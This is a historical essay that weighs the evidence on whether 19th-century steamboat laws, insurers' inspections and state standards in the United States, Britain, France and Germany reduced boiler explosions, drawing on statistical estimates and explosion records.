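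The law required boilers to be tested at one and a half times their working pressure, while the London committee of 1817 had wanted three times. Even a weak test can remove the worst boilers from service if every passenger boat has to take it. Langlois and colleagues think the hydrostatic test was the most important part of the law, but their figures can't confirm this because the test, the licenses and the rules about water all took effect together.

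### The Sultana

In April 1865 the Sultana was carrying more than 2,400 people up the Mississippi, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps. One of its boilers was damaged. A boilermaker at first refused to patch it without making more extensive repairs, but gave in under pressure from the crew. The boat exploded and burned near Memphis, killing more than 1,700 people. That is more than the 1,633 deaths Langlois and colleagues count from all the boiler explosions on the western rivers from 1847 to 1860.

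The 1852 Act already required inspectors to reject boilers with dangerous workmanship and made it unlawful to exceed any passenger limit on a boat's certificate. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* blames corruption and fragmented enforcement more than weak rules. Yearly inspections also offered limited protection against bad repairs made between them.

Six years later, Congress strengthened the inspectorate with *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life on board* steam vessels. The act removed local inspectors who lacked the required qualifications. It also called for gauges that recorded any pressure above the limit and that the crew could not tamper with. These could expose engineers who ran boilers at 170 psi under a 110 psi certificate. The law as later codified in *Title 52 Steam Vessels* put a single supervising inspector-general, appointed by the President,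 in charge of the service.

### Was the unregulated system failing?

The standard history of these laws is a 1966 article by John G. Burke, a historian of technology. In Burke's account, Americans at first believed that owners' self-interest was enough to protect the public. Explosions discredited this belief, and the public and scientifically informed people gradually persuaded Congress to regulate. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, likewise credits the Acts of 1838 and 1852, taken together, with a dramatic fall in explosions and deaths.

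Langlois and colleagues challenged the premise that the unregulated system was failing. Earlier historians had mostly counted disasters. Langlois's coauthor David Denault corrected the list of explosions and combined it with estimates of how far passengers and crew had travelled. The corrections alone lowered the estimated death toll. Louis Hunter, the leading historian of the western steamboats, had estimated that explosions killed 3,270 people nationwide between 1816 and 1848. Denault's total for roughly the same period was 2,221.

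Between 1825 and 1851, before the strong law, explosions on the western rivers rose from 4 a year to 10. But explosions per million person-miles fell by 93%, from 0.0795 to 0.0056.

Langlois and colleagues compare these death rates with those of cars. Boiler explosions killed about 0.07 people per million person-miles in 1839–46, and American cars killed 0.06 per million vehicle-miles in 1957. The comparison makes steamboats look safer than they were because it leaves out fires, collisions and snags (sunken trees). *Quantitative and Qualitative Evidence in the Weaving of Business and Economic History* (Atack, 1999) reports that about 40% of the boats built before 1849 were lost, mostly to snags. In 1852 a steamboat captain assured Congress that fewer than one traveller in a thousand was killed or wounded in a journey of a thousand miles, which allows for almost one casualty per million person-miles.

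Hunter judged that the deaths from all kinds of steamboat accident were not "an excessive price to pay for the advantages of the steamboat". That may be right, but it compares having steamboats with having none, rather than with having them under stricter rules.

### The improvement before 1852 was not steady

The yearly rates and mileages also give the number of explosions before and after each law. The fleet's total tonnage is a second measure of exposure.

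| Years | Explosions | Per million person-miles | Per 10,000 tons of boats a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–30 | 32 | 0.054 | 2.8 |
| 1831–38 | 63 | 0.021 | 1.6 |
| 1839–46 | 67 | 0.0095 | 0.9 |
| 1847–52 | 84 | 0.0085 | 1.0 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 0.0023 | 0.3 |

The table shows that boiler safety improved unevenly, although Langlois and colleagues describe a system that was "steadily increasing boiler safety". Safety improved greatly in the 1830s, very little between 1839 and 1852, and then abruptly after that. By tonnage, there was no improvement in the fourteen years before the 1852 law took effect.

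Neither measure is ideal. Explosions per person-mile would have fallen as boats grew more crowded, even if each boat had stayed just as likely to explode. The tonnage measure misses some real improvement per mile, because boats also grew faster and ran on more days of the year. By both measures, the explosion rate fell by about 70% after 1852.

The 1838 law is harder to judge. Langlois and colleagues tested for a change after it and report that the effect was "never significant", but they do not print the estimate. White writes that the statute prevented no explosions. Yet the rate more than halved between 1831–38 and 1839–46. The requirement that captains open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped could plausibly have helped, because most explosions happened at or near docks.

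But the rate had been just as low in 1831 and 1832, with only two explosions a year. With numbers that small, a real effect is hard to distinguish from luck or from the improvement already under way. So nobody has shown that the 1838 law worked, though it may have.

### Estimating the effect of the 1852 law

To separate the effect of the 1852 law from the general trend, Langlois and colleagues fitted an equation to the logarithm of the annual explosion rate from 1825 to 1860. The equation included a steady trend over time, the average age of the boats, the number of people they carried, and a variable equal to 0 through 1852 and 1 from 1853. The coefficient on that last variable measures the shift once the law was in force.

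That coefficient was −1.049. Because the equation uses logarithms, the law multiplied the rate by e^−1.049, or about 0.35, which means about 65% fewer explosions than the other factors would predict. The uncertainty is wide, with a 95% range from about a third fewer to about four-fifths fewer if each year's figure is independent of the others.

Langlois and colleagues checked whether their equation would show a drop whatever date they chose for the change. They found no significant effect using 1848 or 1850. Using 1854 or 1856, they found a significant effect, but a weaker one than with 1852, as one would expect if the real change came at the start of 1853.

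They then estimated what would have happened without the law by fitting the equation only to the earlier years and extending it to 1860.

| Year | Actual explosions per million person-miles | Expected without the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 0.0022 | 0.0095 |
| 1854 | 0.0048 | 0.0081 |
| 1855 | 0.0029 | 0.0075 |
| 1856 | 0.0013 | 0.0064 |
| 1857 | 0.0014 | 0.0057 |
| 1858 | 0.0018 | 0.0056 |
| 1859 | 0.0026 | 0.0049 |
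| 1860 | 0.0022 | 0.0037 |

The actual rates add up to 0.0190, which is 63% below the expected total of 0.0514. Multiplying the expected rates by the miles people travelled gives about 131 explosions over the eight years, compared with the 47 that occurred. Explosions in those years killed about 12 people each, so another 84 would have killed roughly a thousand.

The gap between the expected and actual rates narrows from 77% in 1853 to 42% in 1860. If the expected rate had kept falling at the same pace, it would have reached the actual 1860 level by about 1864, which would mean that the law brought forward an improvement that was coming anyway. But the projection assumes that the rate would have fallen by about an eighth every year without the law, and it had barely fallen since 1839. If the rate had stayed at its 1847–52 level, there would have been about 177 explosions, and the law would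 have prevented nearly three-quarters of them.

### Reasons for doubt

This is the best statistical evidence on the steamboat laws, but it comes from an unfinished paper. The 1994 version is labelled a first draft. Langlois and colleagues circulated it again in 1995, but it does not seem to have appeared in a journal. Later writers have mostly worked from archives, newspapers and statutes. Bernhardt, for instance, reproduces Denault's figures but makes no new estimate of the law's effect.

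The draft contains mistakes, including one in its test of whether separate equations for the years before and after the change fit the data better than a single equation. The printed calculation has a minus sign where there should be a plus, and gives 5.31. The correct figure is about 3.9, still above the 2.71 needed for significance. The test also counts 1852 as a year under the law, and its second equation estimates four coefficients from only nine years of data.

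The mileage printed for 1830, the worst year in the series, is wrong, but the error doesn't seem to affect that year's explosion rate. The rate matches 15 explosions over about 149 million person-miles, which falls between the mileages for 1829 and 1831, so Langlois and colleagues probably calculated the rate from the correct mileage.

A more serious problem is that the equation handles crowding badly. Boats carrying 1% more people have about 4% more explosions per person-mile in the main version, but about 15% fewer in the version for 1852 to 1860. This difference suggests that the equation can't properly separate crowding from the trend over time. The simple comparison of rates before and after the law doesn't depend on the adjustment for crowding, which is one reason to take the drop seriously.

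Around 1852, independent feed pumps, glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends were also spreading, and the Patent Commissioner had published a report on explosions in 1849. These changes probably helped, but they don't fit the timing of the fall in explosions well. There were 42 explosions in 1847–49 and 42 in 1850–52, and the rate per person-mile fell by only about a fifth. Explosions then dropped from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853. The law may have worked partly by forcing the remaining owners to adopt equipment that better-run boats already had.

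The share of boats with five or more owners also fell, from 32% in 1840 to 14% in 1860, which should have made it easier for owners to supervise their crews. But this change was too gradual to explain a sudden drop.

The western rivers had as many boiler explosions in 1850 as in 1852, so the 1852 law's apparent success there does not depend on comparison with a single unusually bad year. Such a comparison could mislead, because governments often act after an unusually bad period, when things would have improved anyway. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the law passed. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply 238 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852. The larger number may include deaths on other waters or from other kinds of accident.

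Supporters of the law exaggerated in the other direction. In a letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, a man who had campaigned for it claimed that no passengers had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in the law's first seven months. That may be nearly right, since explosions killed only 10 people there in all of 1853, but they killed 114 the next year.

Comparing boats covered by the 1852 law with boats that were not would help more than any refinement of the equation. The law exempted towboats and ferries, and boats without passengers remained under the old inspection system. If explosions became less common on passenger boats but not on the others, the case for the law would be much stronger. Langlois and colleagues did not separate the two groups.

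### What an earlier law might have done

Langlois and colleagues accept that the 1852 law worked, but suggest that the government's research may have mattered more. Their equations do not test this, because they include no measure of the research or of how many people had read it. The effects of the law and the research are also hard to separate, since the law required devices that researchers had studied, such as fusible plugs. Bernhardt reports Denault's view that regulation may have been only one contributing factor, and that people learn to use a technology safely over time, so its first users suffer the most from accidents.

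That is a milder form of harm fatalism, and it fits the 1820s fairly well but the years just before the law poorly. Steamboats had been running on the Mississippi since 1811, yet explosions on the western rivers still killed 1,055 people between 1847 and 1852. The rate then fell by about 70% without any comparable advance in engineering.

Congress could have acted in 1832, when it considered but did not pass a bill that would have paid for federal inspections and made it illegal to raise steam without enough water while a boat was stopped. Over the next twenty years, boiler explosions killed about 2,280 people on the western rivers. The bill was less thorough than the 1852 law, and an inspectorate in the 1830s would have had fewer good engineers to hire. But if the bill had prevented a third of those deaths, about half the proportion that the later law seems to have prevented, about 750 more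 people would have survived.

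## Did insurers' inspections or state standards make European boilers safer?

Most boilers were on land, in mills, mines and workshops, and European governments took very different approaches to them. France began writing rules for their construction and use in 1823. Britain left boiler safety to the owners, some of whom paid private companies for inspections. Prussia began with rules and later required regular inspections by law.

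Historians disagree about what made boilers safer. Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* credits British insurers with reducing explosions, while Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* argues that voluntary inspection never controlled the problem. Inspection probably prevented many explosions, though fewer than a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected boilers suggests. The case for the French construction rules is weaker, because many owners ignored them.

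### Explosions in Britain

A parliamentary committee published these totals in 1870, and Bartrip reproduces them.

| Decade | Explosions | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–09 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1810–19 | 12 | 52 | 36 |
| 1820–29 | 13 | 28 | 21 |
| 1830–39 | 42 | 77 | 118 |
| 1840–49 | 104 | 209 | 338 |
| 1850–59 | 248 | 486 | 588 |
| 1860–69 | 483 | 710 | 926 |

The early totals are almost certainly much too low. Better recording explains some of the later rise, and the growing number of boilers explains more. But Bartrip finds that between about 1840 and 1869 deaths rose faster than the horsepower of Britain's stationary engines. From 1863 to 1868 boiler explosions killed 390 people, while railway accidents in the United Kingdom killed 244 passengers.

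Some victims of boiler explosions had no connection to the boiler. When a boiler burst at a bobbin factory next to a school, the falling building buried 25 children in the playground and killed eight of them.

Explosions then fell from about 48 a year in the 1860s to about 38 a year in 1881–85, and deaths fell from about 71 a year to about 33, although Britain had many more boilers by then.

### An association that refused to insure

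William Fairbairn, whose experiments had shown why flues collapse, often gave evidence at inquests into boiler explosions. In 1851 he told an inquest at Stockport that an association, under either the local authorities or the government, should keep registers of boilers. By 1853 he had ruled out the government. He and his allies invited 635 steam users to join a private association in Manchester, and 271 had enrolled when it opened in January 1855. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings (£1.50) a year for each boiler. In return, an engineer visited several times a year, reported on the boiler's condition and advised the member on saving coal.

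The engineers could only advise. Fairbairn said openly that he also wanted to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Parliament had required guards on textile machinery in 1844 and had since begun to regulate passenger steamships, so mill owners feared it would regulate their boilers next. Bartrip thinks they probably exaggerated the threat.

The association refused to insure boilers because its committee believed that insurance would "induce a carelessness" and so cause more accidents. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. But the refusal meant that the association paid nothing if a boiler burst after its engineers had passed it, and some owners stayed away for that reason. In the 1860s its membership stagnated at fewer than 2,000 boilers.

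### Seventeen shillings for inspection, three for insurance

In 1859 the association's chief engineer left and founded a company that sold inspection and insurance together. According to Fressoz, it charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and 3 shillings to insure it. The total was two-thirds of what the association had charged for inspection alone when it opened. By 1865 the company covered more than 10,000 boilers. Rivals soon followed, including the Midlands company that employed Marten. In 1864 the association gave in and began to guarantee the boilers it inspected, which amounted to insurance.

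The insurers' engineers visited about five times a year and examined the inside of the boiler on one of those visits. They recorded how far corrosion had gone and proposed repairs. The premium depended partly on the boiler's size but mainly on its age, so owners paid more to keep an old boiler in use. This made sense if Marten was right that worn and corroded plates were the main danger.

Judging by the prices, owners were mostly paying for inspection. Bartrip reports that steam users often took out a policy for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get the inspections cheaply. About 2 in 10,000 inspected boilers exploded each year, so an insurer could expect to pay out about 5 pence a year on a £100 policy. Without inspection, the rate might plausibly have been 7 in 10,000, and the expected payout about 17 pence. An inspection fee of 17 shillings, or 204 pence, would therefore have saved the insurer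 about 12 pence in claims.

On small policies, then, insurers inspected because owners paid them to, and not mainly to protect their own money. Bartrip also notes that when the sum at risk was small, companies sometimes did not think inspection worthwhile. Insurers would have had a much stronger motive if policies had covered workers' deaths and damage to nearby houses, but for much of the century insurance against claims by the public was considered contrary to public policy.

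Insurers had little power over careless clients. In 1870 the chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company told Parliament that his company could not condemn a dangerous boiler, only refuse to renew the policy. He knew of owners who had kept using such boilers, sometimes with disastrous results. His colleague Henry Hiller said that most clients disliked stopping production for the internal examination. The company then had to drop the policy or examine only the outside.

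### Who paid for the victims?

More owners might have bought inspections if they had been made to pay for the deaths and injuries their boilers caused. But injured workers seldom won damages. Under the doctrine of common employment, a worker could not recover damages from the employer if a fellow worker's negligence had caused the injury, so an employer could escape liability by blaming the boiler attendant. Courts also rejected claims from workers who had accepted the risk or been careless themselves, and few workers could afford to sue.

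An old rule called the deodand allowed a coroner's jury to put a price on an object that had caused a death and make its owner pay. A factory sub-inspector told Parliament in 1840 of a boiler explosion for which the jury set the price at £10. He added that juries rarely did even that. In 1846 Parliament abolished the deodand and gave the families of the dead a right to sue. An engineer who gave evidence in 1871 knew of no family that had used this right against a boiler's owner.

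Until the 1880s the only official investigation was the coroner's inquest, which took place only if someone had died. Fairbairn complained that jurors did not understand boilers and that most witnesses understood them even less. The usual verdict was accidental death, which Fairbairn thought owners often took "as a licence for a repetition of neglect". A boilermaker told the 1871 committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". Coroners could call an engineer as a witness but had trouble paying for one. In 1870 the government sent a surveyor to help at an inquest in Portsmouth, then refused a similar request from Barnstaple a few months later.

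Insurers wanted owners to bear more of the liability, since this would bring in customers, but they opposed compulsory inspection by the government. When a bill to require it came before Parliament in 1869, board members of one insurance company travelled to London to lobby MPs. The bill's sponsors withdrew it without a debate, and Bartrip thinks this pressure was probably the reason.

The select committee of 1870 was not neutral, since its chairman helped to run Fairbairn's association and four of its members were cotton spinners. It rejected compulsory inspection, partly because it thought preventable explosions too rare to justify it and partly because it feared inspection would make owners feel less responsible. It proposed that the owner of a burst boiler should have to prove that the cause was beyond his control, much as Congress had required of steamboat owners in 1838. It also wanted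 to abolish the doctrine of common employment. Bills based on its report failed in 1871 and 1872.

Parliament strengthened workers' claims against negligent employers in 1880, and in 1882 it passed the Boiler Explosions Act. Its sponsor, Hugh Mason, had succeeded Fairbairn as president of the Manchester association. The Act required owners to report explosions to the Board of Trade, which could hold an inquiry even if nobody had died. It did not require inspections or the certificates of competence for boiler attendants that trade unions had been demanding since 1875.

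The 1882 Act can't explain the fall in explosions. There were 36 in both 1880 and 1881, before the Act passed, and an average of 39 a year from 1882 to 1885. Britain had no technical rules for boilers on land until 1902.

### France puts safety into a formula

At the start of the 1820s, France had only about 200 steam engines. None had yet caused an accident, but Paris newspapers had reported explosions in Britain and the United States. In 1822 the interior minister banned high-pressure boilers within 70 metres of homes, which amounted to banning them from cities.

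*L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820* (Fressoz, 2014) describes how this ban turned into a set of technical standards. The Paris health council, which usually sided with industry, refused to apply the ban. It argued that high-pressure engines used much less coal and that anyone could turn a low-pressure boiler into a high-pressure one by overloading the valve. The council was willing to accept an owner's promise to stay below two atmospheres, but the prefect of police insisted that safety had to come from the construction of the apparatus itself.

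The minister asked the Academy of Sciences for advice, and an ordinance followed in October 1823. It required a second safety valve out of the workers' reach, an idea that came from the London committee of 1817. High-pressure boilers also had to have two discs of lead, tin and bismuth that would melt at the temperature corresponding to the maximum pressure. A government mining engineer tested each boiler before use, stamped the valves and discs, and was supposed to return once a year. The ordinance also banned homes and workshops above the boiler room. In Britain in 1866, after a boiler explosion brought down a textile mill, a government investigator still had to advise owners not to put boilers in the main block.

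To choose the right alloys, the government needed to know how hot steam was at each pressure. Members of the Academy set out to measure this up to 24 atmospheres, using a glass tube 20 metres high that ran up the tower of a Paris school.

In 1828 the mining administration added a formula for the thickness of the boiler:

t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here *t* is the minimum thickness in millimetres, *d* is the internal diameter in centimetres, and *n* is the working pressure in atmospheres. The air outside pushes back with one atmosphere, so only *n* − 1 acts to burst the boiler. The extra 3 millimetres allowed for wear and for the strength that iron lost through bending and heat. For a boiler 80 centimetres across working at 5 atmospheres, the formula gives 0.018 × 80 × 4 + 3, or 8.76 millimetres, about a third of an inch.

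The French rule was very cautious. The pressure acting on that boiler's wall is 4 atmospheres, or about 59 psi, so the stress in the plate is about 2,700 psi. If a seam with a single row of rivets breaks at 28,000 psi, the safety factor is about 10, which agrees with the figure Fressoz gives for the French rules. The Manchester association recommended a factor of 5, and the American law of 1852 allowed about 3. The American law let the typical Mississippi boiler work at 110 psi, while the French formula would have limited it to about 26 psi.

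The administration wanted such thick plates because it expected boilers to wear and hoped they would still pass the test after long use. But the fire damaged very thick plates, so the rules set a maximum of 14 millimetres, which limited a boiler working at 8 atmospheres to about 87 centimetres across. Fairbairn doubted the whole approach because he thought the quality of the metal mattered more than its thickness.

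### What happened when owners ignored the rules

Fressoz found that many owners did not follow these rules, which should have made French boilers among the safest in the world. In 1827 the mining engineer for the Haut-Rhin, in Alsace, reported that only four of its twenty boilers had the melting discs. Courts were reluctant to convict an owner for breaking rules that so many others broke.

Some owners objected to the 1828 rules on technical grounds. An industrial society in Mulhouse refused to apply them strictly, because nobody could check whether a locked-away valve had stuck. According to an engineering manual of 1830, complying gave an owner legal protection even though most accidents came from poor maintenance. The mining engineer's yearly visit did little about maintenance, because he looked only at the outside of the boiler and mostly checked that it had the required devices.

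France had 58 boiler explosions from 1827 to 1848. It had around 3,000 steam engines in 1838, so there were very roughly 9 explosions a year for every 10,000 engines. That is no lower than the rates for Britain and France in the 1860s. The French rate might still have been higher without the rules, but nobody knows Britain's rate for the same years, so we can't compare the two countries.

French mining engineers blamed workers for about a third of explosions, while British inspection bodies blamed them for only about a tenth. Both had an interest in who was blamed. A mining engineer who attributed an explosion to a worn-out boiler was admitting that he had failed to notice the wear. British insurers wanted owners to feel responsible and buy a policy.

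In January 1865 the French government abolished the thickness rule and the yearly visit by mining engineers, after industrialists complained that the rules were holding them back. It kept the requirements for a second safety valve and a water gauge. Explosions did not become permanently more common. The rate averaged about 6 explosions per 10,000 boilers a year in the 1860s and 4.8 in 1882–92. We can learn little from this about the value of thick plates, because Fressoz says the government had already stopped applying the thickness rule.

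France then moved towards the British system. Owners in Alsace founded an inspection association modelled on Manchester's, and others followed. An 1880 decree required every boiler to be inspected inside and out each year, but did not specify who should do it. By the early twentieth century, associations inspected about 30% of the country's 100,000 boilers.

### Inspection as a legal duty in Germany

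Prussia regulated steam engines in 1831, and over the next two decades it added rules on boiler permits and safe operation. According to Poerschke's history of German factory inspection, *Die Entwicklung der Gewerbeaufsicht in Deutschland* (1911), experience showed that boilers also needed continuing checks. A law of May 1856 therefore made regular inspections compulsory. District building officials carried them out at the owners' expense.

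At first the officials examined boilers only from the outside, while they were running, to see whether the safety devices worked. Poerschke thinks this gave only modest protection, because finding damage inside meant shutting the boiler down and climbing in. In some places owners formed associations to do inspections themselves. After a brewery boiler exploded at Mannheim in January 1865, twenty owners in the state of Baden founded a society to inspect and insure boilers, following the British example. Such associations later became the TÜV companies, which now inspect German cars.

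From 1871, an owner who belonged to one of these associations no longer needed the state inspector. In Baden, for example, the Mannheim society supervised its members' boilers, and government engineers supervised the others. An owner could choose between inspectors but, unlike a British owner, could not refuse inspection. Under the German trade code, nobody could start up a new boiler until an inspector had confirmed that it matched its permit.

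Germany also kept better records than Britain. From 1877 it published yearly statistics on explosions, and in 1879 it counted its boilers, using registers that the associations and government engineers had drawn up.

### Did inspection cause the fall in Britain?

Fressoz's main evidence is that in the 1860s, Britain and France each had about 6 explosions a year for every 10,000 boilers, while British boilers inspected by insurers had about 2. As inspection spread, the national rate fell. Bartrip points out that in 1870 private bodies inspected fewer than 20,000 boilers, less than a fifth of the total. A witness told the select committee that the firms that paid for inspection were safety-conscious and kept their boilers in good order anyway.

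The two historians disagree less than they seem to. Bartrip accepts that the inspectors had good safety records, but thinks they failed to control explosions because owners could refuse inspection. Fressoz accepts that about half of British boilers were still uninspected in the 1880s. Much of the dispute is about dates, since Bartrip's figure for the share of boilers inspected comes from the start of the decade in which inspection spread and explosions became rarer.

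A serious selection effect remains. Careful owners contributed to it, and so did insurers, by turning away the worst boilers. If the owner of a rejected boiler kept using it and it exploded, the explosion counted against the uninspected group.

The number of boilers is just as big a problem. Insurers knew how many boilers they inspected, so the rate of 2 per 10,000 is fairly reliable. But nobody counted all the boilers in Britain, and the national rate of 6 depends on insurers' estimate that there were about 80,000. Witnesses in 1870 put the number between 100,000 and 200,000, which, with 48 explosions a year, would give a rate between 4.8 and 2.4. If the highest estimate is right, inspected boilers were hardly any safer than the rest.

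Suppose instead that the rate of 6 is right and that insurers inspected a fifth of all boilers. The others must then have exploded at a rate of about 7 per 10,000. If inspection caused the whole difference between 7 and the inspected boilers' rate of 2, raising coverage from a fifth to a half would have lowered the national rate from 6 to 4.5. The actual rate in 1881–85 was between 3.2 and 3.8, assuming that Britain had 100,000 to 120,000 boilers. So even on assumptions that favour the insurers, the spread of inspection explains only about half to two-thirds of the fall.

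Better boilers probably explain much of the rest. Besides mild steel and drilled rivet holes, Bartrip lists machine riveting and stronger joints between the shell and the ends. These changes must have taken effect slowly, because a boiler could last for decades. Insurers may have sped them up by charging more for old boilers. Deaths fell faster than explosions, and Bartrip suggests that better medical care may have saved some of the injured.

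### Four countries compared

Fressoz also gives figures for four countries in 1882–92, which work out as yearly rates. The last column divides deaths by explosions.

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.5 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

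An American boiler was about 20 times as likely to kill someone in a given year as a German one. It was about nine times as likely to explode, and each explosion killed more than twice as many people.

This gap is strong evidence against the idea that steam power itself required so many deaths. Germany and the United States had about the same number of boilers, and the causes of explosions had been in print for decades. At the German rate, about 95% of American deaths would not have happened, and at the British rate about 92%. Errors in the data are unlikely to change this conclusion, because even if the true gap were half as wide, German boilers would still have been ten times safer than American ones.

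The gap does not show that German inspection would have cut American deaths by 95%, because the countries used boilers differently and many American ones were poor machines in remote sawmills. A rate per boiler also doesn't account for a boiler's size, pressure or hours of use. Some of the difference in explosions may come from how each country counted them. Britain's low number of deaths per explosion, for instance, may reflect the 1882 Act, which required owners to report explosions that killed nobody. Death rates are probably easier to compare, because a death is harder to overlook than a burst boiler.

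These figures also don't show whether insurers or governments did better. Britain, with no compulsory inspection on land, had about half the French death rate. But France had dropped its thickness rule in 1865, so its later record isn't evidence of whether the rule worked. Explosions became less common in both countries, and if the British figure is accurate, the rate fell no faster in Britain than in France. Germany, which had the lowest rates, combined legal duties with private associations. Fressoz concludes that neither state standards nor insurance truly determined safety, and he emphasizes local conditions and political pressure on owners.

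The German figures help with the selection problem. Careless owners in Germany could not opt out of inspection, yet German boilers as a whole exploded about as rarely as the ones British insurers had inspected in the 1860s. If those British boilers had been safe only because their owners were careful, inspecting everyone's boilers should not have produced such a low rate. The comparison makes it more likely that inspection itself prevented explosions, though it is not conclusive, because boilers improved over the two decades it spans.

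Explosions killed 710 people in Britain in the 1860s. If the national rate was 6 per 10,000 and every boiler had been as safe as the inspected ones, about 470 of those people would have lived. If half of the difference arose because the inspected boilers were already safer, inspecting every boiler would have saved about 240. Both figures assume that there were enough trained inspectors, which was not true in 1860. But the inspections required no new invention, and insurers were already selling them for 17 shillings a year.

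## How did boilers on land in the United States become safer?

In the 1880s, an American boiler was about nine times as likely to explode as a German one, and few officials in the United States checked boilers on land. The steamboat laws covered only vessels. In 1869, Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* said that the country had hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water, and judged the states' supervision so inefficient "as almost to amount to nothing".

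American boilers became much safer in the twentieth century. Insurers' inspections probably helped, and so did a construction code that engineers wrote in 1914 and states then made law. But the national data are much poorer than the steamboat data, and electric power was replacing small boilers during the same decades, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

### Sawmills and second-hand boilers

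The best early count comes from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which collected reports of explosions, largely from newspapers. The company counted 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Sawmills and other woodworking shops had 47 of the explosions, more than twice as many as any other kind of business.

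On November 22, 1889, a boiler exploded at a plantation sawmill near Thomson, Georgia, while the workers sat around it mending a belt. The explosion threw the engineer fifty yards and killed him. Another man died within half an hour, and a third was not expected to live. *The Locomotive*, the monthly journal of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, lists 26 explosions for that November and December, at least seven of them at sawmills.

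In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an insurance paper of about 1916, Fitch attributed the high accident rate at sawmills partly to poor care and management. Small, scattered boilers were also expensive to inspect, because an inspector in the South or West might travel a long way to see one boiler, while one in the industrial North could examine several at a single plant.

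Owners short of money had a reason to work a bad boiler harder. Winpenny's *Mill Hands and Boilers* describes a cotton mill in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, that was never far from financial collapse. The boilermaker had patched one of its two boilers three times in a year and a half, and the superintendent had set a limit of 75 psi. But a boiler in poor condition delivers less power, so the crew had to raise the pressure to keep the machines running. In July 1867 the patched boiler exploded at between 100 and 115 psi. Six people died, including an eleven-year-old boy on his first day at the mill.

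Sellers also found new buyers for worn-out boilers. Before Ohio passed a boiler law in 1911, people complained that the state had become a dumping ground for boilers that Indiana and other states no longer allowed. According to Farm Collector, a magazine about old farm machinery, sellers coated these boilers with tar to make them look safe.

Meanwhile, steam pressures were rising. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports that engines typically ran at 30 psi in 1850 and 80 psi in 1890. In a boiler of the same width and thickness, that increase multiplies the stress on the plates by about 2.7.

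### Finding defects for a fee

In 1854 a boiler explosion at a factory in Hartford killed nineteen workers instantly, according to Scholars Collaborative's *1854 Boiling Over*. A few years later, members of a local science club discussed a company that would inspect boilers and guarantee them against explosion. The Civil War interrupted the plan, but Hartford Steam Boiler opened in 1866, selling inspection and insurance together as British companies already did. Fitch writes that it had no American competitor for seventeen years. By 1916 thirteen companies sold boiler insurance, and they spent about half of the premiums on inspection.

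Much of the inspectors' work was dirty and unwelcome. In January 1871 an inspector found boiler scale so hard that he had to break it with a hammer and chisel. The plant's engineer said he had cleaned the boilers three days earlier and objected to another examination. The inspector wrote in his report, reprinted in Scientific American's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company*, that owners often left everything about their boilers to an engineer they assumed was reliable.

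In November 1889 the company's inspectors visited 9,204 boilers. They examined 3,552 of them inside and out and gave 640 a hydrostatic test. They reported 8,746 defects, called 681 of these dangerous, and judged 36 boilers unsafe for further use. If that month was typical and each boiler had one internal examination a year, the company covered roughly 40,000 boilers. ASME puts the national total at about 100,000 in 1890.

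It is harder to tell whether those 40,000 boilers exploded less often than the others. The journal's monthly lists of explosions don't show which boilers the company insured, so they don't allow the comparison British insurers made. Fitch says inspection reduced losses over time, but he gives no figures and was writing for the insurance business.

A rough calculation suggests how many explosions the inspectors might have prevented. According to *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, Cook's history of boiler regulation in California, ASME's first president, Robert Thurston, believed that about a tenth of boilers were in a dangerous condition. That would have been about 10,000 boilers in 1890. About 200 boilers exploded each year, so even if all of them came from the dangerous group, a dangerous boiler had only about a 2% chance of exploding in a given year. At that rate, repairing the 8,420 dangerous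 defects that Hartford's inspectors found in 1889 would have prevented about 170 explosions over the next year, assuming each defect was in a different boiler and owners repaired them all.

The true number was probably much lower, because some boilers had several defects and some owners would have made the repairs anyway. Thurston also thought that uninspected boilers were in worse condition, which would mean that each dangerous boiler was less likely to explode. But if inspections prevented even a quarter of the 170, they prevented about 40 explosions a year.

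Inspectors could not find everything. American Machinist described a boiler that was well made, carefully looked after and not old. It exploded at its usual pressure of 90 psi and killed a Hartford inspector who had been in the boiler room for no more than five minutes.

### The crack at the shoe factory

On March 20, 1905, a spare boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The chief engineer did not trust it, but he had fired it up while the newer boiler was shut down for cleaning. The exploding boiler shot up through three floors and the roof and knocked over a water tower. Part of the wooden building collapsed at once, the wreckage caught fire, and 58 people died. An engineering study estimated that about a quarter as many people would have died if the factory had not stored naphtha, a flammable solvent, behind the boiler house.

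An inspection the previous December had found the boiler in apparently good condition. A factory official said the engineer took his instructions about pressure from Hartford Steam Boiler. After the explosion, inspectors found a crack in a seam where two plates overlapped. A judge ruled that nobody could have discovered the crack beforehand and cleared the company of blame.

The judge may well have been right about that crack. Cracks in overlapping seams often formed between the plates, where an inspector could not see them. A typical report by the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (1907) assured an owner that "the seams show no sign of distress", which was about all a visual inspection could establish.

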